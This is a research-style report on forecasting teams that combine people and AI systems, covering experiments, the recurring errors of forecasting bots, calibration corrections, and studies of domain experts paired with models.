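The people who copied the model should have scored about as well as the model, but they scored 10.4, while even the weakest model scored 7.1 alone. They must have changed some answers for the worse or got worse ones from their conversations. Ming also gave a separate group of 30 people a model that asked questions and withheld its answers. Would-be copiers in that group scored 14.9, about the same as people without AI, which suggests that copying had helped the others. Nine people in the group reasoned with the model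 and scored 4.2, though Ming had sorted them into this category afterwards too. Almost everyone disliked using this model.

The groups may effectively be even smaller than they look, because their sizes of 24, 9 and 9 would fit eight, three and three whole teams. If the members of each team worked the same way, the best result effectively comes from only three teams, whose members discussed the same ten questions. Those teams may also have had easier questions than the models. A lead of 0.8 points over the best models is a difference of 0.008 in Brier score, and MacKay would want a difference of more than 0.02 even over 100 questions.

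The data also show signs of a problem. Ming excluded one participant for an impossible Brier score of −0.005. The scores of people without AI had a standard deviation of only about one point. A calibrated forecaster who gave 82% to the more likely outcome every time would have nearly the same average score, but over ten questions luck alone would produce a standard deviation of almost eight points. Ming acknowledges the low variation and plans a larger study with the styles defined in advance. Until then, the idea that the right kind of reasoning lets people beat the model is worth testing but has little support.

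### Why the results differ

| Experiment | AI partner | Team compared with people alone | Team compared with AI alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Benjamin and colleagues | Statistical models | About 10% better for combined forecasts, mostly for other reasons | No direct comparison |
| Schoenegger and colleagues | GPT-4 Turbo | 24–28% better than with a weak assistant | No direct comparison |
| Csaszar and colleagues | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Better: 0.67 against 0.45 | Worse: 0.67 against 0.74 |
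| Ming | Four language models | Slightly better: 13.6 against 14.7 | Worse: 13.6 against 5.5 |

Part of the disagreement comes from mixing up two comparisons, team against person and team against AI. The older experiments are known for showing that AI improves human forecasts, and the newer ones for showing that people make AI forecasts worse. Both can be true of the same team. In the earlier example, the AI's typical error is 10 points, the person's is 12, and their errors have a correlation of 0.6. If the person gives 86% of the weight to their own view, as SAGE's users did on average, the team's squared error is 0.0126, which is lower than the person's 0.0144 but higher than the AI's 0.0100.

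In that example the best weight for the person's forecast was 28%, and the team beats the AI as long as the weight stays below twice that, or 56%. Above 56%, the team does worse than the AI alone, even though the person has useful information. An experiment in which people choose their own weights therefore tests at once whether they know something the AI doesn't and whether they can judge how much weight to give it.

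The result also depends on whether the person or the AI is more accurate alone. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone reviewed 106 experiments in 2024 and found that teams did, on average, 0.23 standard deviations worse than the better of the human and the AI alone. Teams tended to beat both when people were more accurate than the AI, as with the bird pictures, but to do worse than the AI when the AI was more accurate, as with the fake hotel reviews. Results were also better on tasks such as writing. Losses were typical when people had to decide on an answer, which is much closer to what forecasters do.

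The forecasting experiments fit this pattern. SAGE's statistical models were slightly weaker than a good crowd, so adding them to a crowd could help. Gemini was far better than the investors, and Ming's models were far better than her unaided participants. In both experiments, adding people made the result worse on average. The meta-analysis covers many tasks and mostly older AI, so it can't be used to estimate the size of the effect in forecasting, but the losses in the 2026 experiments are unsurprising given its findings.

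It also explains why earlier reviews are more optimistic. *Human and Algorithmic Predictions in Geopolitical Forecasting* (Mellers, McCoy and colleagues, 2023) lists several cases in which people improved on a computer. In two six-month tournaments on clinical trials of vaccines and treatments, a system that combined human forecasts with trial databases beat the statistical model alone. In another, averaging managers' predictions with a model's gave better forecasts of catalogue sales and coupon use than either gave alone.

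*Hybrid Intelligence Forecasting*, a more recent review, also concludes that combining people and machines often improves accuracy. It says that AI underperforms when a problem is complex or uncertain, or when data are scarce. That is a fair description of a statistical model given only a series of past values, but a poor one of an AI forecaster that reads the news and ties with Metaculus's Pros on questions about one-off events.

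The choice of people limits the newer experiments in the opposite direction. Csaszar and colleagues used managers and three investors, and Ming used volunteers who had answered a flyer. By Bates and Granger's rule, a person whose typical error is twice the AI's can help only if the correlation between their errors is below 0.5. The limit is far looser for a Pro who is as accurate as the AI, so ordinary participants failing to improve on a much stronger model is weak evidence about what a Pro would do. In Abeliuk and colleagues' study, the better forecasters could also tell when to rely on the computer, though that computer was much easier to second-guess than a current AI forecaster.

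Finally, the experiments differed widely in how much access people had to information that the computer lacked. SAGE's users could read about a coup or a strike that ARIMA couldn't take into account. GPT-4 Turbo's training data ended in April 2023 and it had no internet access, so it couldn't look up the current rouble rate, but anyone with a browser could. Csaszar and colleagues gave people and models the same text, so people could contribute only their judgement. An AI forecaster with search tools can find the news and the exchange rate itself, so to improve its forecasts, a person working with one today has to know something it can't find or notice when it has misread what it found.

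## Which errors do AI forecasters repeat, and who corrects them?

A person who checks an AI forecaster can improve its forecasts most by finding errors that recur. If a system regularly overrates the chance that announced mergers will go through, someone who notices the pattern can lower every later merger forecast. A one-off miss, such as a run that overlooks a news article, doesn't show which way the next forecast will be wrong. Averaging several runs reduces the effect of one-off misses, but it doesn't remove an error that every run makes.

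*AIA Forecaster* (Alur, Stadie and colleagues, 2025) reports results for a system built at the investment firm Bridgewater, which mostly used OpenAI's o3 model. On 498 ForecastBench questions, averaging ten runs improved the Brier score from 0.1182 for a single run to 0.1140. Averaging ten independent runs removes nine-tenths of the variance between them, so a typical run must have been about seven percentage points from the system's own long-run average. Unlimited further runs would have lowered the score by only another 0.0005. The rest of the score came from chance in the outcomes and errors that the runs shared.

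When AI forecasters repeat an error, it can look like agreement. Metaculus' *Strategy Advice from AI Forecasting Bot Makers* includes answers from 37 people who entered bots in its spring 2026 tournament. One described a bot that made "a very silly assumption across every quasi-independent predictor".

### The kinds of recurring error

In August 2026 de Neufville, who works with the AI forecasting company Preseen, listed the flaws he saw in current systems. They can't read some web pages that people can. They sometimes misapply probability, trust their own reasoning too much, or miss connections that other forecasters would make. He expects the trouble with web pages to be fairly easy to fix and the other flaws to be harder, though he notes that people make the same mistakes. He gives few examples, but bot makers have reported many. They have also reported another common fault, misreading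 the resolution criteria.

**Unreadable pages.** De Neufville names JavaScript as a particular obstacle, because many sites use it to load their figures after the page opens, and a program that downloads only the page's source may miss them. Sometimes the bot has no instruction to read a page at all. One bot maker in a 2025 Metaculus survey took days to realise that the bot should read the pages linked in each question, and called this a major disadvantage. GreeneiBot2, which won the spring 2026 tournament, takes screenshots of those pages and has a model read them, using a tool that a person has to build only once.

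**AI forecasters sometimes misread resolution criteria.** According to Metaculus' *AI Forecasting in 2026* (2026), bot makers repeatedly report bots that treat open questions as already resolved. Metaculus tells its bots that the event in a question has not yet happened. Without this instruction, a bot may find an earlier event that fits the wording and answer yes with near certainty. One maker lost 90 points by leaving it out. Another maker's worst result, almost twice as bad as the next worst, came from not telling the bot that questions about events "before" a date ask only about future events. Taking the median of several bots' forecasts protects a team when one bot makes such a mistake, but not when most do.

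**Misapplied probability.** On numeric questions, a bot gives several values and the chance that the answer falls below each. One bot put the 90th percentile at 25.3 after giving 27.9 for a lower percentile, which is impossible because a higher percentile can't have a lower value. About 30% of its runs on numeric and multiple-choice questions failed, usually because of errors like this. A few lines of code can catch these errors.

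The same maker found that models tended to answer in steps of 5% or 10%, even when told to be more precise. Rounding to the nearest 5% adds only about 0.0002 to the average Brier score, and rounding to the nearest 10% adds about 0.0008. Rounding matters more near 0% and 100%, especially under Metaculus's logarithmic scoring.

AI forecasters can be underconfident or overconfident, apparently depending on the system, so a correction that helps one can harm another. Alur and colleagues say that language models hedge, often giving 60% to an event with a true chance of 85%. But a bot maker who switched to Claude Opus 4.6 halfway through the spring season found it overconfident and blamed it for a poor result.

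AI forecasters can miss connections between relevant facts. Alur and colleagues published part of o3's reasoning, dated 21 July 2024, about whether the swimmer César Cielo would still hold the 50-metre freestyle world record on 20 August. The model noted that the pool in Paris was opening for training, but the published excerpt doesn't mention the Olympic race over the same distance, which took place within those 30 days. The model also worked out the chance of a new record in a random week (about 0.13%) but didn't convert it to a monthly chance. It gave Cielo a 97% chance of keeping the record, and he kept it, so neither omission did much harm.

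In *The Forecast Critic*, Bhan, Zhang and colleagues (2025) found a similar weakness in a controlled test. They showed models charts of past sales with a forecast and promotion dates. The models were worst at detecting forecasts that left out the effect of an upcoming promotion, even though earlier promotions had visibly raised sales.

### Do some question types expose more errors?

Metaculus' *FutureEval Spring Results* compares the spring scores for each question type with those from Q2 2025. As before, positive scores favour the bots. The standard errors are rough estimates based on an assumed score spread of 18 points for every question type.

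| Question type | Q2 2025 | Spring 2026 | Questions in spring | Standard error in spring |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes/no | −14.8 | −2.51 | 63 | 2.3 |
| Multiple choice | −32.9 | −5.02 | 9 | 6.0 |
| Numeric | −23.2 | +3.47 | 21 | 3.9 |

None of the spring scores is two standard errors from zero. The difference between numeric and yes/no questions is only about 1.3 standard errors, so the table is weak evidence that bots have a particular strength or weakness. (The contest had 27 numeric questions, but the published score seems to cover only the 21 with continuous answers. The overall average of −1.25 fits if the bots scored about 1 on the other six.)

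The improvement since 2025 is clearer, and some of it probably came from people fixing specific faults. In Q2 2025, Metaculus's own bots, three of which were on the bot team, did not receive the upper and lower limits of numeric questions. Metaculus later improved how its prompt handled these limits. Another maker's biggest loss in 2025 came from a mistake involving millions. By 2026, GreeneiBot2 had special code to build numeric forecasts and check them against the platform's rules. Better models must also have contributed, since scores rose on all three types.

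Scores on numeric questions can also overstate bots' forecasting skill. Metaculus rejects forecasts that put almost no probability within the allowed range, so bots aren't penalized for their worst numeric mistakes. Some bot makers also noticed that certain answers had to be whole numbers and put all the probability on those values, which people can't easily do by clicking on a chart. Metaculus changes the format of such questions when it finds them, because the extra points don't reflect better forecasting.

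### Correcting confidence with a formula

A person doesn't need to adjust each forecast to correct a constant tendency to hedge. The AIA Forecaster applies a formula, known as Platt scaling, to its final probability:

Corrected forecast = pᵃ ÷ (pᵃ + (1 − p)ᵃ)

Here p is the original forecast and a is a fixed number, which Alur and colleagues set at √3, or about 1.73. For an original forecast of 60%:

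0.60^1.73 ÷ (0.60^1.73 + 0.40^1.73) ≈ 0.67

The formula raises a 70% forecast to 81% and an 85% forecast to 95%, leaves 50% unchanged, and moves forecasts below 50% towards zero. Raising a forecast from 60% to 67% improves accuracy only if events given a 60% forecast happen more than about 63% of the time, the midpoint between the two forecasts.

On the 498 ForecastBench questions, the correction improved the score of the averaged forecasts from 0.1140 to 0.1076. This improvement is better evidence of hedging than the reasoning examples that Alur and colleagues print. In one, o3 gave a 60% chance that an index of corporate bonds would rise over a month. The index rose, but it had risen in about 61% of past months, so 60% was a sensible forecast.

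Training on human ratings may make models hedge, as Alur and colleagues suspect, but some of the caution probably comes from combining forecasts, since superforecasters' median forecasts also improved with almost the same correction (their best value of a was 1.72). If ten forecasters each know a different reason to expect an event, each may give it only a 60% chance. Their average will then also be 60%, although all the reasons together would justify a higher forecast. The AIA Forecaster's best value was 2.27, which suggests that it hedged more than the superforecasters did.

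The value of *a* has to suit the system. In spring 2026, bots that made their forecasts more extreme tended to score lower, according to Metaculus' *What AI Forecasting Strategy Works Best*, though chance could explain the correlation of −0.30. Several bot makers had tried such corrections and removed them. But when Metaculus fitted a similar correction to bots' forecasts from the first half of 2025, it improved their Brier scores on yes/no questions by 0.016. Fitting *a* to past results can reveal whether forecasts are too cautious or too extreme, since a value above 1 moves them away from 50% and a value below 1 moves them towards it. When Alur and colleagues fitted the correction to a different set of questions, they kept a little over half of the improvement.

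Even a perfectly fitted correction can't add missing knowledge, because the formula never changes the order of the forecasts. If a system gives a strike a higher probability than an election upset, it still does after the correction. In late 2024, Metaculus found that the top bot and the Pros were both well calibrated. The Pros were more accurate because their forecasts had better statistical resolution, meaning they better separated events that happened from those that didn't. This kind of correction could not have given the bot that advantage.

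### Averaging with market prices

Traders' judgement could correct some of the errors the formula left. Alur and colleagues tested the AIA Forecaster on 322 prediction markets about politics, economics and technology, at five dates each, which gave 1,610 questions. The system scored 0.126 and the market price scored 0.111, where lower is better. A weighted average of the two scored 0.106.

The best mix gave the market price about two-thirds of the weight and the system one-third. With a market price of 40% and a system forecast of 70%, the combined forecast would be 50%. Under the earlier formula for the best weight, these figures imply that the two forecasts typically differed by about 21 percentage points. A plain average would then have scored about 0.107, so the gain didn't depend on finding the exact weight.

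Combining the AI system's forecasts with market prices improved on the system's score by about 16%, so human judgement added value here, at least if the prices mainly reflected people's views. However, a market pools the views of many traders, so the result doesn't show what one reviewer could add. The system is also a year old. The five forecasts about each market were closely related, which makes the evidence weaker than 1,610 separate questions would be.

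On 76 ForecastBench market questions, combining the system's forecasts with the market price made them slightly worse (0.079, against 0.075 for the system's own forecasts). The system's forecasts probably already reflected the price, because 0.075 matches its score after seeing the price, and it scored 0.085 without it. Alur and colleagues instead concluded that the price added nothing on these questions.

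Good Judgment argues that an AI anchored to market prices will overreact to prominent news whenever traders do. That is plausible, but the AIA Forecaster would have been less accurate on the ForecastBench questions if the price had been hidden. A builder could instead record forecasts made with and without the price, then check which are more accurate after big news.

### What bot makers learn from past forecasts

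Bot makers correct bots more directly than anyone else does, and they are often neither professional forecasters nor experts in the questions' subjects. Seven of the top ten makers in spring 2026 were hobbyists. Makers read a bot's past reasoning, look for mistakes it could repeat, and change its instructions or code.

Some of the problems bot makers found were technical. One maker added an expensive model that used up the daily budget in about four questions, after which every forecast came out as 50% without warning. Jan Flatley-Feldman, who built the highest-placed open-source bot in spring, lost 80 points on one question because of a units error. He now uses an AI tool to review the biggest misses every month. Other makers wrote their own judgement into their bots' instructions. One told the bot to give less weight to politicians' statements and more to their actions, and thought this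 filtered out some noise.

Metaculus has surveyed bot makers after several tournaments to see which habits go with better scores. In fall 2025, 39 makers responded, including 29 prize winners. The table shows results for three habits. For spring 2026, and for fall 2025 where given, r is the correlation between the habit and a bot's score.

| Habit | Q2 2025 | Fall 2025, prize winners | Spring 2026 |
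|---|---|---|---|
| Reviewing outputs by hand | +1,041 points (−223 to 2,305) | 66% did it | r = 0.00 |
| Capping extreme forecasts | – | r = +0.48 | r = −0.03 |
| Calculating base rates carefully | – | r = +0.38 | r = +0.02 |

The promising results from 2025 did not recur. They may have been luck, since Metaculus tested many habits on small groups, or the newer bots may have needed less correction. The spring result for manual review comes from only 37 bot makers, so a true correlation of about 0.3 in either direction is still possible.

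A survey like this is also a poor way to measure how much review helps. A maker with a badly flawed bot has more reason to read its output, and a yes/no answer doesn't show whether the maker found anything. Prize winners had to complete the survey and other makers didn't, so the sample is unusual. Only an experiment that assigned some makers to review their bots' output and others not to could separate the effect of review from the kind of people who do it.

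One comparison from 2025 comes a little closer to isolating the effect of human review because two bots used the same model, Gemini 2.5 Pro. Metaculus's own bot averaged 4.59 points per question, while TomL2bot, whose maker had carefully reviewed its outputs, averaged 9.53. He was not a typical reviewer, since he had written the original prompts for Metaculus's bots. He had also capped the forecasts and combined several runs, and the intervals for the two scores overlapped, so review may not explain the difference.

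Capping a bot's probabilities makes more sense as protection against occasional large errors than as a way to improve ordinary forecasts. Suppose a bot's maker caps its forecasts at 95%, and the bot would otherwise give an outcome 99%. On Metaculus's scale, the cap lowers the bot's score by about 4 points if the outcome happens and raises it by about 161 if it doesn't. The cap therefore raises the average score if the bot's 99% forecasts are wrong more than 2.5% of the time. A bot that occasionally misreads a date could easily exceed that rate, but one whose maker had fixed the problem might do better without a cap.

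Makers' corrections can backfire too. In 2025 one maker saw that a bot had done badly the previous quarter when it predicted yes. After changing the model, the maker stopped the bot from submitting any forecast above 50% on yes/no questions. Other bots answered those questions correctly and gained points. The maker later thought that upgrading only the model would have worked much better. Another maker finished 20th in fall 2025 with a simple bot, added several corrections without testing them properly, and fell to about 63rd in spring.

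Testing a correction on past questions is difficult because the bot's searches can return pages that contain the answer. Alur and colleagues estimated that about 1.65% of their search results leaked answers this way. The leaks had little effect on the AIA Forecaster's score, but an open-weight OpenAI model relied on them so heavily that its seemingly excellent results were unusable. A bot maker who tests only on past questions may keep a change that only helps the bot find leaked answers.

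### Can a reviewer spot a faulty forecast?

In research at Amazon, Bhan and colleagues tested how well people and models notice faulty forecasts before the outcome is known. They made 500 charts, each showing an artificial series of past values and a forecast. Half the forecasts were sound, and the rest had the wrong trend, a shift up or down, a stretched or compressed cycle, or random spikes.

One human expert had an F1 score of 0.97 on a mix of these faults, against 0.88 for the best model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet. F1 combines the share of faulty forecasts that a reviewer catches with the share of flagged forecasts that are actually faulty, and a perfect score is 1. With equal numbers of sound and faulty charts, these scores correspond to roughly 15 mistakes by the expert and 60 by the model. The models spotted wrong trends well but struggled with stretched or compressed cycles, which the expert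 found easy.

The study is a limited guide to forecasts of world events. It had only one human reviewer, and Bhan and colleagues kept the most visible faults, which a careful person could see without knowing the subject, whereas an unjustified 70% chance of a ceasefire looks the same as a justified one. The models are also old, so the result doesn't show that people still have an advantage over the models of late 2026. Newer models in the study didn't always do better, though. Claude Opus 4, for example, did worse than Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

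The AIA Forecaster offers some evidence on how a reviewer should use an AI's probabilities, although its reviewer is another copy of the model. When the reviewer only read ten forecasts and their reasoning and chose a final number, it tended to give outlying opinions too much weight and scored 0.1168, worse than the 0.1140 from plain averaging. The score improved to 0.1125 when the reviewer identified facts on which the forecasts disagreed, looked them up, and changed the average only if it was highly confident.

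Looking something up seems to explain the difference. The same may be true for people, and in Ming's pilot those who used a model to confirm a guess had the worst scores. But neither Bhan and colleagues nor the bot makers' surveys compared an AI's forecasts of world events with versions corrected by experts, so it remains unclear whether expert review makes such forecasts more accurate. Alur and colleagues still advise human oversight for high-stakes decisions, because models can invent facts and reason inconsistently.

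### Fixing an error once

Suppose a bot misreads the date on 2% of questions, and each misreading adds 0.5 to its Brier score for that question. These errors worsen its average score by 0.01, four times the improvement a reviewer would make by moving every forecast five points to exactly the right probability. A reviewer who checks 100 forecasts will find about two of these errors and can correct them. If the reviewer also adds an instruction that stops the misreadings, the bot will avoid about 20 errors in the next 1,000 forecasts without anyone checking them.

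After that, checking individual forecasts helps less. If only one forecast in a hundred still has a visible fault, a reviewer who correctly judges 97% of sound forecasts and 97% of faulty ones will raise about three false alarms for every real fault. Changing the flagged forecasts without investigating them first could do more harm than good.

Some recurring errors are harder to fix. One maker in the 2025 survey thought that instructions could fix some faults in reasoning, but that systematic ones needed better models. Another warned in 2026 that specific rules have too many exceptions and recommended teaching general judgement instead. A new model can also introduce new errors, as the maker who switched to Claude Opus 4.6 found, so a person or an automated system has to keep checking for them.

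A person may not be needed to correct these errors. In spring 2026, one maker had its bot read its own earlier output and use tools to correct it, and credited this for a late rise in the rankings. But across the survey, bots whose models criticised their own forecasts did no better than others (r = −0.07), and neither did bots whose makers let a model run experiments on the system (r = +0.04).

When a researcher compares a human-AI team with the AI alone, the AI's score already includes the benefit of its developer's fixes and, for some bots, of the crowd forecasts they start from. A reviewer may therefore appear to add nothing even though the same person's earlier fixes made the AI's forecasts accurate.

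## Does expert knowledge of the subject add information the model lacks?

Bot makers can fix a misread date without knowing anything about epidemics or elections, but a domain expert might add knowledge of the subject that the AI forecaster lacks. Combining an AI's forecasts with market prices can't show whether specialists do this, because nobody knows what the traders knew. The best evidence comes from neuroscience and medicine, where experts who were no more accurate than the models could still improve the models' predictions, but those models were much weaker than today's.

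### Why experts have a poor reputation as forecasters

In *Expert Political Judgment* (2005), Philip Tetlock reported that credentials such as academic rank, degree and type of employer were a poor guide to a forecaster's accuracy and mattered less than style of thinking. According to the Journal of Accountancy, he collected 82,361 predictions from 284 people who made their living by commenting or advising on political and economic trends.

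Collins, in *Expert Political judgment*, describes how participants in Tetlock's project rated the likelihood of three possible outcomes from 0 to 10, with the ratings adding up to 10. One question might ask whether a government would lose, retain or strengthen its position at the next election, and another whether economic growth would be below 1.75%, above 3.25% or in between. The project ran for almost 20 years so that Tetlock could compare the ratings with what happened. Simple algorithms beat the experts, although Collins, in *Tetlock's Expert Political Judgment*, points out that others did even worse than they did.

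Almost everyone in Tetlock's study knew a lot about politics or economics, so the weak link between rank and accuracy shows only that a full professor had little advantage over a junior colleague, not that knowledge is useless. Tetlock also ran a more direct test by putting questions to experts outside their own subject, and they did about as well as the specialists. That is fairly strong evidence that specialist knowledge added little on his questions, but they were broad questions that could apply to almost any country, which favours anyone who knows how often governments fall.

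Tetlock also compared the experts with the algorithms but did not test whether combining the two would have beaten the algorithms alone. By Bates and Granger's rule, adding the experts' forecasts could have improved on the algorithms' even if the experts were less accurate.

### Neuroscientists against language models

In *Large language models surpass human experts in predicting neuroscience results*, Luo, Rechardt and colleagues (2024) made a test called BrainBench from abstracts in the *Journal of Neuroscience*. Each question shows a study's real abstract and a copy with altered results, and the task is to pick the real one. In one question, the two versions differ partly in whether activating opioid receptors in a region of the thalamus "suppresses" or "enhances" the firing of its neurons.

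The 171 experts were mostly doctoral students, postdoctoral researchers and academic staff. They were right 63.4% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing and an average of 81.4% for the language models. When Luo and colleagues kept only the fifth of human answers with the highest self-rated expertise on the question, accuracy rose to 66.2%, still about 15 percentage points below the models.

Luo and colleagues calculated each model's perplexity on each version, which measures how badly the model's word-by-word predictions fit the text. They counted the version with the lower perplexity as the model's answer, so the models never stated or explained their choices. This method could reward a model for detecting awkward wording. But the models did much worse when they had only the sentences with altered results, so they were also using the background and methods.

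The questions that were hard for models differed from those that were hard for the experts. The correlation in question difficulty was 0.75 between one model and another, but only 0.15 between a model and the experts. This made the experts promising partners despite their lower scores.

### Weighting experts by their confidence

Yáñez, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *Confidence-weighted integration of human and machine judgments for superior decision-making*, tested the partnership on a second set of 100 questions. GPT-4 had written the altered abstracts for this set, and the gap between people and models was smaller. The same 171 experts supplied 503 answers, each with a confidence rating on a slider. Their accuracy at each level of confidence appears in the 2024 version by Yáñez and colleagues:

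| Expert's confidence, out of 100 | Answers | Correct |
|---|---|---|
| 33 or less | 174 | 63.2% |
| 34 to 66 | 185 | 66.5% |
| Above 66 | 144 | 81.9% |

The experts were right about 70% of the time overall. They were paired with three chat models from Meta's Llama 2 family, which were slightly more accurate.

To combine the answers, Yáñez and colleagues used logistic regression, a standard way to turn several pieces of evidence into one probability. Call the two versions of an abstract A and B. An expert who picks A with a confidence of 80 counts as +80, and one who picks B with the same confidence counts as −80. The model's number is the difference in perplexity between the versions, with a plus sign if it favours A and a minus sign if it favours B. Then

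Evidence for A = b₀ + (b₁ × expert's number) + (b₂ × model's number)

Probability of A = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−evidence))

The values of b₀, b₁ and b₂ are fitted to questions with known answers. A member whose confidence better predicts whether its answer is right gets a larger weight. To answer each of the 100 questions, Yáñez and colleagues used weights fitted to the other 99.

Suppose b₀ is 0, b₁ is 0.018 and b₂ is 2 (invented weights). The model favours A by 0.5 points of perplexity, which contributes +1.0 to the total and on its own gives A a 73% chance. If an expert picks B with a confidence of 80, that adds −1.44. The total is then −0.44, the chance of A falls to 39%, and the team answers B. If the expert's confidence is only 20, the total is +0.64, the chance of A is 65%, and the team answers A.

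Adding an expert improved the accuracy of all seven possible teams of one, two or three models. Pairing a model with an expert also produced more accurate forecasts than pairing it with a second model, even though the second model was more accurate than the expert.

When Yáñez and colleagues ignored confidence and counted every answer as +1 or −1, teams with an expert no longer reliably beat teams without one. In a team of two with fixed-size votes, the member with the larger weight wins every disagreement (unless b₀ is large enough to matter). If that member is the model, the expert can never change its answer. When confidence is included, the expert can overrule the model if the expert is sure and the model's preference is slight.

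The seven improvements are weaker evidence than seven independent results would be, because all the teams shared the same 503 human answers and the same three models. An accuracy figure based on 503 answers has a standard error of about two percentage points. The reported p-value of less than 0.0001 reflects how much accuracy varied between teams, and is little help in judging how the result would change with other experts or abstracts.

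Results on other tasks give some support. Yáñez and colleagues found that adding a person also helped image-recognition programs identify noisy pictures, this time whether or not they used confidence. UCSF CODEX's *Human-AI collaboratives improve DxEx* summarises a 2025 study in which mixed groups of clinicians and language models diagnosed written cases better than either did alone.

### Why forecasts are harder to combine than choices between abstracts

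A BrainBench question has two possible answers, each equally likely before anyone reads the text. Someone forecasting a ceasefire, however, has to work out how often similar conflicts stop, what the resolution criteria count as a ceasefire, and how much can happen before the deadline. An expert may know the conflict very well and still get one of these wrong.

BrainBench's scoring is also more forgiving than a Brier score. An expert helps on BrainBench by moving the team's probability to the right side of 50%, whether it ends up at 55% or 95%. A Brier score depends on the exact probability, so an overconfident expert can make it worse even when right about which outcome is more likely.

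Yáñez and colleagues could fit their weights immediately because they already knew the answers. A forecasting team has to wait for outcomes, and by the time it has 99 of them, it may be using a different AI forecaster.

The models are also old. Meta released Llama 2 in 2023, and Yáñez and colleagues deliberately chose models that weren't the best on the test, because a vastly superior partner may leave a person nothing to add. They expect human partners to help less if models keep improving. Their result shows that experts can improve the predictions of a model somewhat better than they are, but it is weak evidence that neuroscientists would improve those of a leading model of late 2026.

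### A test for knowledge the algorithm lacks

*Human Expertise in Algorithmic Prediction* (Alur, Raghavan and Shah, 2024) presents a way to find where experts can add information. If two patients have identical chest X-rays, a program that sees only the X-rays must give both the same diagnosis. If a doctor can tell better than chance which of such patients are ill, the doctor must be using information the program lacks.

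Identical X-rays are very rare, so Alur, Raghavan and Shah look for groups of cases that are effectively identical to a chosen set of programs. Within such a group, no program's predictions have more than a slight relation to the outcomes:

|Cov(program's prediction, outcome)| ≤ α

Cov is the covariance, which is zero when two quantities have no linear relation, and α is a small number. The next step is to calculate the covariance, c, between the expert's predictions and the outcomes in the same group. Alur, Raghavan and Shah prove that a simple formula based on the expert's prediction then beats every program in the set by at least

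4c² − 2α

in Brier score. If the expert's predictions have no relation to the outcomes in that group, c is zero and the formula ignores them. A team can therefore use the expert on some cases and rely on the program for the rest.

One study tested three radiologists and eight programs from the leaderboard of a public competition on 500 chest X-rays. They had to detect atelectasis, a partial or complete collapse of the lung. Overall, the radiologists and the programs did about equally well. But all eight programs gave a positive diagnosis for 148 patients, nearly 30%, so their answers could not separate the ill from the healthy among them.

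The published percentages imply that 106 of these patients had the condition and 42 didn't. The last column below gives the Brier score if each patient's probability of having the condition is set to the share of patients with the same diagnosis who had it.

| Who made the diagnosis | Ill patients identified, of 106 | Healthy patients cleared, of 42 | Total correct | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
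| All eight programs | 106 | 0 | 106 | 0.203 |
| Radiologist 1 | 89 | 18 | 107 | 0.187 |
| Radiologist 2 | 77 | 20 | 97 | 0.196 |
| Radiologist 3 | 99 | 8 | 107 | 0.196 |

Replacing the programs with a radiologist would have gained one correct diagnosis at best, and with the second radiologist it would have lost nine. Yet all three had useful information. When the first radiologist said a patient was ill, the chance was 79%, and when the same radiologist said the patient was healthy, it was 49%. Using those two probabilities is clearly better than giving all 148 patients the same 72%. (The scores are slightly flattering, because the probabilities come from the same patients.)

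However, the "correct" diagnosis was the majority vote of five other radiologists, so some of the three radiologists' advantage may come from sharing their colleagues' habits. Forecasts of world events mostly avoid this problem, since an election result doesn't depend on what political scientists expected.

The radiologists saw only the X-rays, like the programs, so this test measured how well they read the evidence. In a second experiment, people had more information than the program. They looked at photos of groups that had attempted an escape-room puzzle and guessed which had succeeded, while the program used 33 features of each photo, such as the number of people and their ages. The program was right 72.2% of the time and the most accurate group of people 67.3%. However, the people's guesses still predicted success among photos that the program could not distinguish.

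### How the test would work for an AI forecaster

To test whether an expert adds information, a researcher could group questions by the AI's probability. Suppose an AI forecaster gave about 70% to each of 200 events, and 140 of them happened. The AI is well calibrated on these questions, but its forecasts don't show which 60 events would not happen. Suppose an expert also forecast all 200, without seeing the AI's numbers, and gave half of them more than 70%. If 78% of the events in that half happened and 62% of the others did, the expert knew something that the AI's probability left out.

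Changing the forecasts to 78% and 62% would improve the average Brier score on these questions by 0.0064. The 16-point difference is about 2.5 standard errors. With only 50 questions, the same difference would be little more than one standard error, which chance could easily produce.

This version doesn't show that the knowledge is specifically human, because a second AI forecaster might separate the questions just as well. A stricter version would use only questions on which several AI forecasters roughly agree. Alur, Raghavan and Shah expect human opinions to be especially useful in such cases, because programs with similar training data can make the same mistakes. The researcher should also choose the groups before learning the outcomes, because anyone who searches through enough groups afterwards will find some in which the expert did very well by chance.

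The disagreement test that Tiwari and colleagues used for language models gives a single best weight across all the questions. Grouping the questions by subject can show that an expert helps on court cases, say, but not on elections, though this requires more questions.

### Political scientists, Metaculus and three AI forecasters

Bright Line Watch's *A Partial Democratic Rebound?* (2026) compares experts' forecasts with those of a forecasting community and AI systems from the companies Mantic, Preseen and FutureSearch. Bright Line Watch is a group of political scientists who monitor American democracy. In July 2026 they asked 568 of their colleagues to estimate the chances of six events, using exactly the same resolution criteria as questions on Metaculus.

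| Event | Period | Forecasts |
|---|---|---|
| The president suspends habeas corpus, the right to challenge detention in court | 2027–2028 | 4–11% |
| Officials block or remove a nominee for statewide office from the ballot | 2025–2026 | 2–5% |
| The Justice Department announces an investigation or prosecution of a high-profile opponent | 2027–2028 | 46–61% |
| The government charges a journalist under the Espionage Act | 2027–2028 | 13–30% |
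| Two or more losing candidates for governor or senator in competitive races refuse to concede | 2026 elections | Political scientists 14%, Metaculus 17%, AI systems 26–42% |
| The president or another official tells federal law enforcement not to enforce a court order | 2027–2028 | Metaculus 45%, political scientists and AI systems 11–24% |

The political scientists were close to the Metaculus community on concessions but closer to the AI systems on court orders, so the two large disagreements weren't both between people and AI.

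The political scientists' past forecasts were too pessimistic, so Bright Line Watch adjusted their median using the record of earlier forecasts and outcomes. This is sensible, but it means that the table shows expert knowledge plus a statistical correction that the AI forecasts did not receive. Bright Line Watch also lists Mantic's forecasts as from 16 June, the experts' as from no later than 27 July, and the community's as from 11 August, so the community had up to eight weeks more news than the others.

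All six questions were still open when Bright Line Watch completed its comparison in August. Two depend on the elections of 3 November, and the other four run until the end of 2028. Even when they resolve, six outcomes will provide very little evidence about who forecasts better. On concessions, for example, the political scientists' 14% was a better forecast than the median AI's 37% only if the true chance was below 25.5%, and one election isn't enough to establish whether it was.

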